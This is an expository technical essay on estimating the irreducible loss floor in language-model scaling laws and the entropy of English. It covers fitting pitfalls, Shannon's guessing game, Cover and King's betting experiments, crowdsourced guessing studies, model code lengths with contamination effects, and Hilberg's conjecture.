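A fit can trade a lower floor for a smaller exponent only within limits, and a floor of zero is usually outside them. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size for six models from Pythia, a public series of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They did this once with a constant for the floor and once without one, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. Leaving out the constant cut the exponent by nearly half and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. Henighan and colleagues also left out the constant in their fit for language, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the resulting exponent of 0.07 is too low for the same reason.

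Part of the improvement is automatic, since an extra parameter can only bring a curve closer to six points. But the two-curve example also suggests that the improvement should be large. A pure power law drawn through the first and last points of curve 1, at x = 1 and x = 1,000, misses the midpoint by 0.09 nats, while curve 2 misses it by only 0.009. Ruling out a floor of zero is therefore much easier than choosing between floors of 1.70 and 1.80.

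The constant in the Pythia fit is also higher than E because every model trained on the same amount of text, so the constant includes the loss that more text would remove. With the refitted Chinchilla values, that part would be about 0.13 nats at 300 billion tokens, though Pythia's text and tokenizer differ from Chinchilla's.

Ignatov ran a simulation in which a zero floor is much harder to rule out. He generated error rates that fall all the way to zero and fitted them with a constant plus a power law. His curves have the form

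error = exp(−[a(x − x₀)]^h)

where x is now the logarithm of the resource, such as compute or the number of parameters, and h is between 0 and 1. At h = 1 the error is an ordinary power law. At lower values of h the improvement slows down more and more, but never stops. Each simulated experiment had 11 measurements over a 160-fold range of the resource, with random errors of about 2%, to match the typical published curve in his collection.

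The fits returned positive floors. The fitted floor was 98% of the lowest error in the data for h = 0.05, 53% for h = 0.5, 45% for h = 0.6 and 1% for h = 0.99. A longer experiment at h = 0.6, with 22 measurements over a 3,000-fold range, still gave a fitted floor of 52% of the lowest error. Among the 117 published curves in his collection, the median fitted floor is 96% of the lowest error, and the simulation produces the same figure at h = 0.10. A high fitted floor is therefore no evidence that the published curves have real floors, although they may.

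Ignatov connects this result to a known problem in survival statistics. When a treatment cures some patients, the proportion who have not relapsed falls at first and then levels off at the cured fraction. In a five-year study, a patient who would relapse in year 20 looks the same as a cured one, so researchers cannot determine the cured fraction without an assumption about late relapses. The largest model in a scaling experiment corresponds to the end of the follow-up, so errors that would disappear only at a much larger scale look the same as errors that would never disappear.

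His results concern error rates in image recognition, medicine, materials science and other fields, not the loss of language models. An error rate can reach zero if every question has a findable answer, whereas most researchers expect text to have some entropy, so his percentages don't carry over. The mechanism can still operate on a language model's loss, if some part of the loss falls very slowly. Suppose the true law is

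L = 1.60 + 0.20 x^−0.02 + 1.20 x^−0.18

The middle term might come from rare facts that only very large models learn. It falls by only 0.026 nats between x = 1 and x = 1,000. The three-run formula gives a floor E of 1.75 instead of 1.60, yet the resulting curve matches the true one to within 0.001 nats over the whole range. No realistic experiment of that size would detect the mistake. Ignatov proves that when the measurements are exact, the three-run formula can only overestimate the floor of any curve made up of a floor and a mixture of decaying power laws.

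He also tested the fitted floors by changing the resource on the horizontal axis. If the floor belongs to the task, it should be the same whether the axis shows parameter count or running time. For ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, three fits gave floors of 0.112, 0.124 and 0.085, and no single value lay inside all three 90% intervals. The image constants from Henighan and colleagues agreed across two axes, but they came from data that reached the flat part of the curve.

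### Errors that more runs do not remove

Training more models of the same sizes in the same way reduces sampling error, but not the error caused by a formula with the wrong shape or by biased losses.

Barkeshli and colleagues found signs that the usual formula has the wrong shape for the Chinchilla data. The formula uses one data exponent, β, for all model sizes. When they fitted loss against the amount of text separately for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two extreme values. The separate fits had a mean squared error about six times lower than the usual formula, though some of that gain comes from having many more parameters to adjust. In a fairer test, they held back a random fifth of the runs and predicted their losses. A neural network and another flexible method had errors almost half as large as the formula's. They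 recommend these methods for interpolating between runs, but neither has a constant that could serve as E, so anyone who wants a floor has to fit a formula afterwards.

If the exponent changes with model size but the fit assumes it is constant, the fitted value of E shifts to compensate for some of the error. Adding runs would then make the estimate of E more precise, but it would still be biased.

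Some researchers fit broken power laws, in which the exponent changes at one or more points along the curve. If the exponent decreases within the range of the data, the bend looks like the start of a plateau, and fitting a formula without a break overestimates the floor. If the exponent changes beyond that range, the change can't be detected from the data. For example, suppose the reducible part of curve 1 fell with exponent 0.18 up to x = 1,000 and with exponent 0.09 after that. The floor would still be 1.80, but the loss would reach 1.85 at x = 2 × 10¹² instead of 5 × 10⁷.

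A good fit doesn't show which shape is right. Ignatov compared a constant plus a power law with another three-parameter formula, adapted from survival statistics, on his 117 curves. When he left out one measurement at a time and predicted it from the rest, the median errors were 2.60% and 2.57%.

Poor tuning of small models is another source of bias. The scaling formula describes the best loss that a model of a given size can reach, but researchers only observe the best loss among the training settings they tried. Lourie and colleagues found that small models need a much longer search than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law with 4 settings per size and couldn't estimate one reliably with 16. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated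 poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

An incomplete search over settings can only leave the loss too high, and it leaves small models further from their best loss than large ones. This makes the left end of the curve too steep, which increases the curvature and raises the fitted floor. In the three-run example with a 1,000-fold range, a smallest run that is 0.05 nats too high moves E from 1.80 to 1.86. Repeating the same few settings reproduces the bias, so researchers have to try new ones. The learning-rate schedule also matters. When Lourie and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of each run, the squared error of their predictions for larger models fell by 98%.

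Even a perfect fit to well-tuned models might give a floor that belongs to one kind of model. Merrill and colleagues work out when this would happen. In their theory, predicting text requires many separate skills, and a given architecture can represent some of them exactly but not others. A token that needs an unlearned skill has a loss of L₀. Learning the skill lowers the loss by Δ if the architecture can represent it and by a possibly smaller amount Δ′ if it can only approximate it. If a share e of the skills can only be approximated, the floor is

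E = L₀ − (1 − e)Δ − eΔ′

With invented values of L₀ = 4.0, Δ = 2.4 and Δ′ = 2.0, an architecture that has to approximate 10% of the skills has a floor of 1.64, and one that has to approximate 5% has a floor of 1.62. If Δ′ instead equals Δ, approximation takes more parameters and text but eventually works just as well, so every architecture has a floor of 1.60. Merrill and colleagues found no clear evidence that the floors of their three designs differ, and think the case where Δ′ equals Δ may fit their data better. However, the free-exponent interval for the transformer's floor is 0.76 nats wide, so they could easily have missed a difference of 0.02 nats.

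Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens and got E = 2.80 nats per token, about one nat above the refitted Chinchilla value. The two fits differ in depth, context length, text and tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, but a longer context is known to lower the loss.

The fitted floor also depends on the training text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on real web pages and on three kinds of artificial text. They produced the simplest kind by choosing each token according to how often it follows the previous one in real text. They generated the other two with a one-layer and a two-layer language model. The floor was lower for text with more structure that a predictor could use. It was about 5.40 nats per token for the simplest text, 4.04 for the one-layer model's text, 3.81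 for the two-layer model's text, and 3.18 for the web pages.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, add that a new training procedure can change both the floor and the exponent, and that a fitted exponent describes only the model family and range of scales used in the fit.

### Useful predictions, and better estimates of E

Scaling laws predict loss well near the data they were fitted to, so someone who uses them to plan training runs might think it matters little that the fitted floor moves. The laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters gave accurate predictions at 268 million. Merrill and colleagues extrapolated much further, from runs with at most about a billion parameters and 160 billion tokens to the losses of finished models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter transformer took roughly 1,100 times as much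 compute as the largest run in the fit, and the prediction was off by 1.7%.

That success is weak evidence about the floor. The paper's predictions came from the free-exponent fit. The last column below shows what the same formula predicts with the fixed-exponent coefficients from the paper's table.

| Transformer | Observed loss | Predicted with E = 1.65 | Predicted with E = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
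| 7 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 2.17 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.02 |

The fit with the higher floor predicts the smaller model's loss better, while the other fit is more accurate for the larger model. Both are good enough for planning a training run, although their floors differ by 0.10 nats. The finished models followed a different learning-rate schedule from the runs used in the fits, which could explain the fits' prediction errors.

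Ignatov found the same pattern for error rates. When he fitted the lower-compute two-thirds of each curve and predicted the rest, including a constant reduced the median error in the logarithm of the error rate from 0.205 to 0.074. The constant improved predictions even though its value was an unreliable estimate of the floor. Over such short extrapolations, reusing the nearest measured value did about as well, with an error of 0.076.

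The most direct way to improve the estimate of E is to train over a wider range of scales, including models large enough for the curve to flatten. In the three-run example, widening the range from 1,000-fold to a million-fold cut the effect of a 0.01 error from about 0.05 nats to 0.01. But Lourie and colleagues calculate that if text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Many small runs would reduce the bias from poor tuning, but they can't replace measurements close to the floor.

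Researchers can also narrow the interval for E by adding assumptions from outside the fit, such as fixing the exponents on theoretical grounds or requiring models trained on the same text to share a floor. The resulting value is only as good as the assumption. They can check the method on artificial text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, by calculating the true entropy from the frequency table and seeing whether a fit to small models recovers it. A method that passes this check could still fail on human writing, where the remaining improvements may come much more slowly.

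Papers could make some of the uncertainty visible by reporting it differently. Ignatov recommends publishing every fitted floor with the range of scales used to fit it. Zhao and Ren recommend repeating runs with different random seeds, holding back some of the larger scales as a test, and checking the errors for trends, which can reveal that the exponent or the floor is changing. They also illustrate how a forecast's uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but their error band treats the floor as known exactly. A realistic band for a language model would have to be wider because the floor is also estimated, and wider still if it allowed for more than one form of the formula.

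The best outside information would be an estimate of the text's entropy that doesn't rely on a scaling law. An estimate of 1.80 nats per token, with an error of 0.02, would rule out curve 2, because no predictor could reach that curve's floor of 1.70. An estimate of 1.70 would leave both curves possible, because a model's floor can be higher than the entropy of the text.

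## Estimating the entropy of English by having people guess and bet

Researchers can estimate the entropy of English without a scaling law by having people predict text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon first used tables of letter frequencies. For text made up of 26 letters and the space, he calculated that the uncertainty about the next letter was 4.03 bits without any context, 3.32 bits given one preceding letter and about 3.1 bits given two. He had no tables for longer sequences, but English speakers have a good idea of how an unfinished phrase will continue, so he designed a game to measure that knowledge.

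### The guessing game

The subject sees the beginning of a passage and guesses the next letter until she gets it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. She then guesses the following letter with the correct text so far in front of her. The alphabet has 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, because Shannon left out punctuation and capitals. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject was right on her first guess 79 times and on her second 8 times, and she needed more than five guesses 8 times.

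The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the guesser, who always made the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from the counts alone, because wherever the list has a 3, the twin's third guess is the correct letter. The counts therefore have the same entropy as the text, but their statistics are much simpler, since most of them are 1.

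For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter from the start, which gave 100 predictions at every context length from 0 to 14 letters. The subject could consult frequency tables, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a further test with 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80% of the time. The only subject was Shannon's wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Shannon thanks her and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experiments.

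### Turning guess counts into bounds

Let q₁ be the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on. If the subject always guesses letters in order of their true probability, the entropy H of the next letter, given the context she sees, lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose a subject gets 70% of letters on the first guess, 20% on the second and 10% on the third. The bounds are

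upper: 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16 bits

lower: (1 × 0.5 × 0) + (2 × 0.1 × 1) + (3 × 0.1 × 1.585) = 0.68 bits

Two very different texts could produce these counts. In one, the three most likely letters have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position, so the entropy is 1.16 bits, the upper bound. In the other, half of the positions allow only one letter, 20% allow two equally likely letters, and 30% allow three equally likely letters. The first guess is still right in 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 70% of positions, the second in 20% and the third in 10%, but the entropy is only 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.585 = 0.68 bits, the lower bound. Shannon proved the lower bound by splitting the counts into choices among equally likely letters, as in the second text, and showing that no text with the same counts can have less entropy. Having the subject guess more letters doesn't close the gap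 between the bounds, because the counts depend only on how she ranks the letters and not on how sure she is.

These are some of the bounds he calculated:

| Preceding letters | Lower bound, bits per character | Upper bound, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The range that people still quote comes from the last row, which is based on about 100 predictions. The rest of the data show how noisy estimates from so few predictions are. The upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five letters of context to 2.8 with six, although extra context can never raise the entropy. This rise remains even after Shannon smoothed the counts to remove the worst fluctuations. He summarized the result more cautiously than the range suggests, putting the entropy at "something of the order of one bit per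 letter".

The upper bound holds for any consistent guesser, however skilled, but the lower bound requires an ideal one. For example, if a text alternates A and B and a subject who misses the pattern always guesses A first, half of the letters take her one guess and half take two. Both formulas then give 1 bit, although the true entropy is zero. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that Cover and King, who ran their own experiment after Shannon's, called the lower figure a "lower bound to an upper bound". Shannon knew that his proof did not cover human guessers. He still thought 0.6 was a safe lower bound, because rough calculations suggested that the possible next letters in real text differ enough in probability to more than make up for a person's mistakes.

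One of his side experiments suggests how large those mistakes are. A text has the same entropy in both directions, so an ideal predictor faces as much uncertainty guessing backwards as forwards. His subject found guessing backwards much harder, yet her first guess was right for 66 of 101 letters, compared with 70 going forwards. She needed more than eight guesses for 9 letters going backwards and 4 going forwards. The difference is small enough to be chance, but human error would make the backward results worse, as they were.

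Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* estimates where in Shannon's range the answer is likely to lie. He had a compression program play the guessing game on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The size of the compressed file gave the program's code length, which he compared with the bounds calculated from its guesses. The code length was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound on the first 10,000 characters, and 63% on the whole novel. The same fractions of Shannon's range would be 1.23 and 1.04 bits. These are estimates of the loss Shannon's subject would have scored if she had given probabilities, assuming her confidence varied from letter to letter much as the program's did. Levitin and Reingold (1994) refined both of Shannon's bounds.

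### Betting on the next letter

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) replaced guesses with bets, which show how confident the subject is. Before each letter, the subject divides all her capital among the 27 symbols. She gets back 27 times her stake on the correct symbol and loses the rest, so a subject who knows nothing and bets evenly neither gains nor loses.

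Suppose the text so far is "SHE OPENED THE" and the next four letters are D, O, O and R. The subject starts with a capital of 1:

| Letter | Share of capital on it | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| O | 0.50 | 91.1 |
| O | 0.80 | 1,968 |
| R | 0.90 | 47,830 |

If Sₙ is the capital after n letters, the entropy estimate in bits per character is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

In the example this is 4.755 − 15.546/4, or 0.87. Each win multiplies the capital by 27 times the share bet on the correct letter, so the 27s cancel and the estimate is the average of −log₂ of those shares: (2 + 1 + 0.32 + 0.15)/4 = 0.87. A bettor's result is therefore her cross-entropy loss, the quantity researchers report for language models.

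Like a model, a bettor reaches the entropy only if she bets on each letter in proportion to its true probability. Betting everything on the most likely letter would maximize her expected winnings on that bet, but her first mistake would leave her with nothing. *Elements of Information Theory*, a textbook Cover co-wrote, includes a proof that an ideal bettor's estimate converges on the entropy as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the source's statistics stay the same throughout, which the textbook calls unlikely for English.

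In the first experiment, 12 subjects bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Their individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. The usual figure for the whole group, also given in *Elements of Information Theory*, is 1.34. Averaging the 12 final capitals gives about this value because the average depends mostly on the winner's capital, which can be hundreds of times larger than that of a bettor who did only slightly worse. Even if the other 11 had ended with nothing, dividing the winner's capital by 12 would raise the estimate only from 1.29 to 1.34.

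Teahan and Cleary report that a weighted average of the subjects' bets gave 1.25 bits, lower than any subject's individual result. The average can do better than the best subject because different people do well on different letters. In a second experiment, two subjects bet on text from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

All these results are close to 1.3, but 75 letters is a very short test. If a subject puts 0.1% of her capital on a letter whose probability was 10%, that one misjudgment raises her average over the passage by 0.09 bits per letter. Teahan and Cleary ran their compression program, trained on the rest of Malone's work, on the short passage that Cover and King had chosen. It needed 1.73 bits per character, compared with 1.49 on a whole chapter from the same book. The passage may have been unusually hard, at least for a program, and a different one could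 have given too low an estimate by being unusually easy.

Betting also penalizes poor calibration, which the guessing game does not measure. Suppose one letter has a 98% chance of coming next and the other 26 symbols share the remaining 2% equally. The entropy is 0.24 bits. A cautious subject who bets 80% on the likely letter and spreads the rest evenly has an expected loss of 0.46 bits, almost twice as much. In the guessing game, the same caution would not affect her score, because she would still guess that letter first.

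### The Mechanical Turk experiment

Later repetitions of the guessing game mostly gave higher values. Ren and colleagues describe two of them. In one, two subjects had upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits with 100 characters of context. In the other, eight people reading from four books had values from 1.62 to 3.00 bits with 32 characters of context. With so few people and so little text, nobody could tell how much of this variation came from the subjects, the books or chance.

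Ren and colleagues therefore ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, again reduced to 27 symbols. They had also tried the betting version, but most people gave up because they had to set odds on all 27 symbols for each letter.

Even in the guessing version, most people didn't reach the end of a sentence, because they were allowed only as many guesses as the sentence had characters. Those who got furthest had made the fewest wrong guesses, so the predictions with the longest contexts come from better guessers or easier sentences. Ren and colleagues limited this bias by using only the first 70 characters, where more than 85% of subjects were still guessing. Those positions averaged nearly 2,000 predictions each, about 20 times as many as Shannon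 had.

The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.407 bits, at the 70th character. To estimate the value for unlimited context, they fitted the upper bounds with the formula

F(n) = h + A n^(β−1)

where n is the position of the character and h is the limit. This has the same form as a scaling law, with context length in place of model size or data. It gave h = 1.39, while a second formula that fitted equally well gave 1.35. A third gave 1.57, which they rejected because it was higher than values they had already measured.

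The limit h and the irreducible term E have the same weakness. Ren and colleagues note that a curve with no constant term would fit the first 70 characters reasonably well, so their data don't rule out an entropy rate of zero. Scheibner and colleagues recount a similar dispute over Shannon's original experiment. Shannon thought the entropy was levelling off at around 100 characters, while Hilberg later argued that the numbers fit a steady decline in proportion to 1/√n.

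With so much data, Ren and colleagues could measure how much a smaller experiment would have varied. They drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from their sessions (one person working on one sentence) and refitted the curve to each subset:

| Sessions in each subset | Mean estimate of h | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.340 | 1.124 to 1.467 |
| 500 | 1.405 | 1.349 to 1.455 |
| 1,000 | 1.412 | 1.383 to 1.438 |

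Small experiments give estimates that are noisy and biased downwards. Letters that take 15 or 20 guesses are rare, so a small sample misses many of them and makes the text look more predictable than it is. The original figure of 1.3, from 100 predictions, may be too low for this reason.

The paper's headline estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits. Entropy measures the best possible prediction, so Ren and colleagues wanted to exclude careless or less fluent subjects. They ranked the sessions by average number of guesses and fitted the curve to the best 1,000. But this also selects easy sentences and lucky guesses. It would also favour anyone who looked up the sentence online, which the researchers could not prevent. Any of these could push the result below the true entropy of the full set of sentences, so 1.22 is not a reliable upper bound. It also has no error range, because they had only one set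 of 1,000 best sessions to fit. The estimate of about 1.4 from all sessions is a safer upper bound, though it includes the careless subjects.

### Setting these figures beside a model's loss

These figures are too imprecise to distinguish between the original Chinchilla value of E, 1.69 nats per token, and the refitted 1.82. At four characters per token, the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character becomes 1.66 to 3.60 nats per token, which includes both values. The two values differ by about 0.045 bits per character, slightly less than the width of the narrowest interval in the table above, and that interval covers only sampling error.

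The other errors are larger, and the choice of text may be the largest. Teahan and Cleary ran one compression program on four bodies of text, all reduced to 27 symbols:

| Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| King James Bible | 1.46 |
| Malone's six volumes on Jefferson | 1.54 |
| Jane Austen's novels | 1.60 |
| Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of English | 1.90 |

The program did much better on Malone's prose than on the mixed collection, and nearly all the well-known human figures come from his first volume. Shannon noted that people usually do worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry, which may partly explain why the *Wall Street Journal* sentences gave a higher value. A language model's training text is a mixture of web pages, books and code, and nobody has measured how well people predict that mixture.

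The human subjects also saw a reduced alphabet, without the capitals, digits and punctuation that a language model has to predict. Teahan and Cleary found that reducing ordinary text to 27 symbols made it compress about 10% better. If people's scores changed by the same proportion, an upper bound of 1.3 would be about 1.4 on ordinary text. In most of these experiments, the subjects also had much less context than the models. A hundred letters is about 25 tokens, while the models used to fit the irreducible loss read a thousand or more.

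Comparisons that ignore these differences can look more convincing than they are. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a language model's loss on 925 Reddit stories as 2.56 nats per token. Assuming three to four characters per token, this is 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character, which they call consistent with the classic estimate of one bit. With the ratios of 3.59 to 4.79 that Scheibner and colleagues measured on other text, it would be 0.77 to 1.03 bits. All of these values lie between 0.6 and 1.3, but at four characters per token, so would any loss from 1.66 to 3.60 nats per token. The stories also have little in common with a biography of Jefferson.

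A fair comparison would give people and a model the same passages, with the same preceding text and all the punctuation left in, and score both by the probabilities they assign. It would show which predicts better, but both scores would still be upper bounds on the entropy.

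## What language models' own code lengths say about the entropy of text

A language model does the same task as Cover and King's bettors, but researchers can measure its code length on millions of characters and give it far more context than any human subject has had.

### Why a code length bounds the entropy

Because the KL divergence is never negative, the average code length of any model is an upper bound on the entropy. This holds even for a poor model, though the bound is loose.

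Methods that count how often sequences occur, without a model, lack this protection against underestimating entropy. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) counted sequences of up to six characters in text from people and from language models, then extrapolated to unlimited context. About 45 symbols allow more than 8 billion six-character sequences, far more than his samples could cover. As in the small guessing experiments, missing the rare cases makes the text look too predictable. Two of his extrapolated entropies were negative, which is impossible.

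The upper bound assumes that the model's probabilities don't depend on the test text, which is false if the model trained on that text. Suppose a model gives half its probability to an ideal predictor of the source and spreads the other half evenly over a million documents it has memorized. Each memorized document then takes at most 21 bits to encode, 1 for the half and 20 for the choice among a million. A web page of 4,096 tokens would normally take more than 10,000 bits, so the measured loss on memorized pages is close to zero, whatever their entropy.

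Good results on fresh text don't rule this out. In the example, an unseen document takes at most 1 bit more to encode than it would under the ideal predictor. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), however, claim to prove in *Know Your Limits* that any amount by which the loss on training text falls below the entropy must reappear as extra loss on unseen text. Their proof applies the upper bound to both texts together, but the bound fails for a model that has trained on one of them, and the memorizing model is a counterexample.

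Partial contamination is harder to notice. If a model that scores 0.75 bits per character on clean text has memorized 5% of the test set, its measured average is about 0.71. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between the original and refitted Chinchilla floors.

Badger and Neligeorge quote 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 (671 billion), both on excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82 nats per token converts to between 0.55 and 0.73 bits per character. A score of 0.54 on Chinchilla's own mixture of text would therefore show that the floor is too high, if the model had not trained on the test text. The published scores are weaker evidence because the Pile has been public since 2020, so either model may have trained on parts of it, and because its mixture of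 prose and code differs from Chinchilla's.

### Earlier bounds

*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown et al., 1992) used a model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Trained on more than 500 million words, the model achieved 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, with capitals and punctuation left in. *Meaning to Form* (2019) applies the same method to the entropy of word forms.

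Takahira and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of them 7.8 gigabytes. They extrapolated the compressed size per character to unlimited text and got rates that were positive but about 20% lower than without extrapolation. Scheibner and colleagues point out that such a compressor starts with no model of the language and builds one as it processes the text, whereas a language model is trained beforehand. Part of the improvement on longer texts therefore comes from the compressor adapting to the language.

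Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, extrapolated the losses of neural networks to unlimited training text and context, and got 1.12 bits per character for English. This value isn't a strict upper bound on the entropy, because the fitted curve may be wrong, but the measured code lengths of later models are well below it.

### Code length and context

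Scheibner and colleagues measured how the code length changes as a model gets more context. They used OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, each with about a billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and a model with 1.7 billion that they trained on part of DCLM, a public dataset. For the main comparison, they ran each model on the first 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model) of 30,000 long documents from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then averaged the loss at each position across documents. The average at the 2,000th token, for example, is the code length with about 2,000 tokens of context.

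With 100 characters of context, the code lengths on web text lie within Shannon's bounds. They keep falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models give almost identical code lengths. The DCLM model, which had at least 100 times less training text than the others, does somewhat worse, but its curve has a similar shape.

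About half of the decline comes from a growing share of tokens that become almost certain once the model has enough context. The other half comes from a slight drop in uncertainty about the remaining tokens. In copies of the DCLM model saved during training, code lengths at short contexts soon got close to their final values, while those at long contexts improved much more slowly. Further training might therefore lower the long-context end of the curve most.

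Code length varies greatly by genre. On Wikipedia it also keeps falling, though less steeply at long contexts than on web pages. On poetry it is much higher and seems to reach a plateau. Because the poetry curve extends to about 8,000 characters, longer than most poems, much of the later context may come from other poems and be of little help.

A separate measurement supports the long-range pattern without using a language model. Scheibner and colleagues calculated the mutual information between characters, which is the number of bits one character gives about another at a given distance. On web pages it falls roughly as distance to the power −0.12 and is still measurable thousands of characters away. This doesn't prove that distant characters depend on each other directly, because a page written in capitals would produce the same kind of correlation.

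One reason to be careful with the web curve is that context length is almost the same as position in the document, because every sample starts within 100 characters of the beginning of its document. If the ends of long web pages contain more boilerplate or repeated comments, the code length will fall for that reason too. Predicting the same tokens with the preceding text cut to different lengths would separate the two effects.

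The other reason is contamination. Once a model has seen enough of a memorized page to identify it, it can predict the rest almost perfectly. Memorization would therefore produce a falling curve and a growing share of near-certain tokens, which is what the researchers observed. Contamination is a real risk for C4, because they trained their own model on a filtered subset of it. As a check, they included time-stamped BBC news articles, some too recent for the models to have trained on. They report that code length falls with context in all their collections, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But they can't tell whether the differences between genres come from the text itself or from how much of each genre the models trained on.

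### Agreement between models

Close agreement between three models could come from a shared limitation rather than from all of them being near the entropy of the text. Two models that used only the frequencies of single letters would agree perfectly, at Shannon's 4.03 bits per character, and both would be far above the entropy. All four models in this comparison are transformers trained largely on web text, so they may share limitations too.

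*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes another check. If a model is accurate, its code length on real text should match the entropy of the text it generates. Scheibner and colleagues similarly compared the code length with the uncertainty in the model's own predictions on the same text. The two agree closely at long contexts for three of the models. For Qwen3 the uncertainty is lower than the code length, so the model is overconfident. The letter-frequency models would pass this check too, because their average uncertainty and code length are both 4.03 bits. Good calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a model's code length to reach the entropy of the text.

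Other evidence suggests that these models are still some way above the floor. With the refitted Chinchilla values, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.18 nats per token, or roughly 0.06 bits per character. Yet Qwen3, with eight times as many parameters as OLMo 2, did no better on web text, possibly because Alibaba trained it further after pretraining, which can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. If so, the two models' agreement is partly a coincidence. In the models that Merrill and colleagues tested, the loss was also still falling between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a billion parameters is unlikely to be enough to reach the floor.

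### Hilberg's conjecture

If the code length never levels off, the entropy rate could be zero. The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg suggested this in 1990 after replotting Shannon's graph on logarithmic axes. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he saw about a dozen points close to a straight line and conjectured that the total entropy of n characters grows in proportion to √n, so the entropy per character would shrink towards zero.

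Later researchers use a more general form. If H(n) is the total entropy of n characters, then

H(n) = hn + cn^β

where h is the entropy rate, c is a positive constant and β is between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next character is roughly h + βcn^(β−1), the same kind of curve that Ren and colleagues fitted to human guesses. Hilberg's original version has h = 0 and β = 0.5. Using compression programs on much longer texts, researchers have obtained a β of about 0.8, according to Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*.

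The evidence for the power-law term mostly has no bearing on h. Researchers usually test for it by measuring how much information one block of text gives about the next block of the same length, which is

2H(n) − H(2n) = c(2 − 2^β)n^β

The terms in h cancel, so the result is the same whether or not the entropy rate is zero. The compressor also matters. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, gives power-law growth even for artificial sources that have only a few parameters and shouldn't show it. Another method gives power-law growth for natural language but not for those sources, so it is better evidence that the growth is a property of language.

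A simple artificial source called a Santa Fe process shows how the power-law term can arise while the entropy rate h stays positive. It generates a text as a series of statements about yes-or-no facts. The first statement about a fact needs one bit to encode the answer, and later ones need none because the answer is already known. New facts become rarer as the text goes on, so the average number of bits per statement used for answers falls as a power of the text's length. The choice of which fact to mention next remains random, which keeps h above zero.

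Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, constructs a source whose entropy rate is zero. Each number recurs on a fixed schedule, and only its starting point is random. Once a number has appeared, a reader can predict all its later appearances, so surprises keep getting rarer. He considers these processes too rigid to be useful models of language. They show only that a zero rate is mathematically possible for a source with this kind of growth.

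He also explains why the existing arguments for a zero rate in real language are weak. Hilberg relied on guesses made with at most 100 letters of context. Some researchers have cited the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which have no constant term, but fits that include one are numerically unstable, so its absence is weak evidence for a zero rate. Another argument uses how fast the longest repeated passage grows as a text gets longer. That growth implies a zero rate only for Rényi entropy, a relative of Shannon's entropy that gives more weight to the most probable texts, and Shannon's rate can still be positive. For example, if one document in a thousand were the same endless notice, the Rényi rate could be zero even though the other 999 were just as unpredictable as before.

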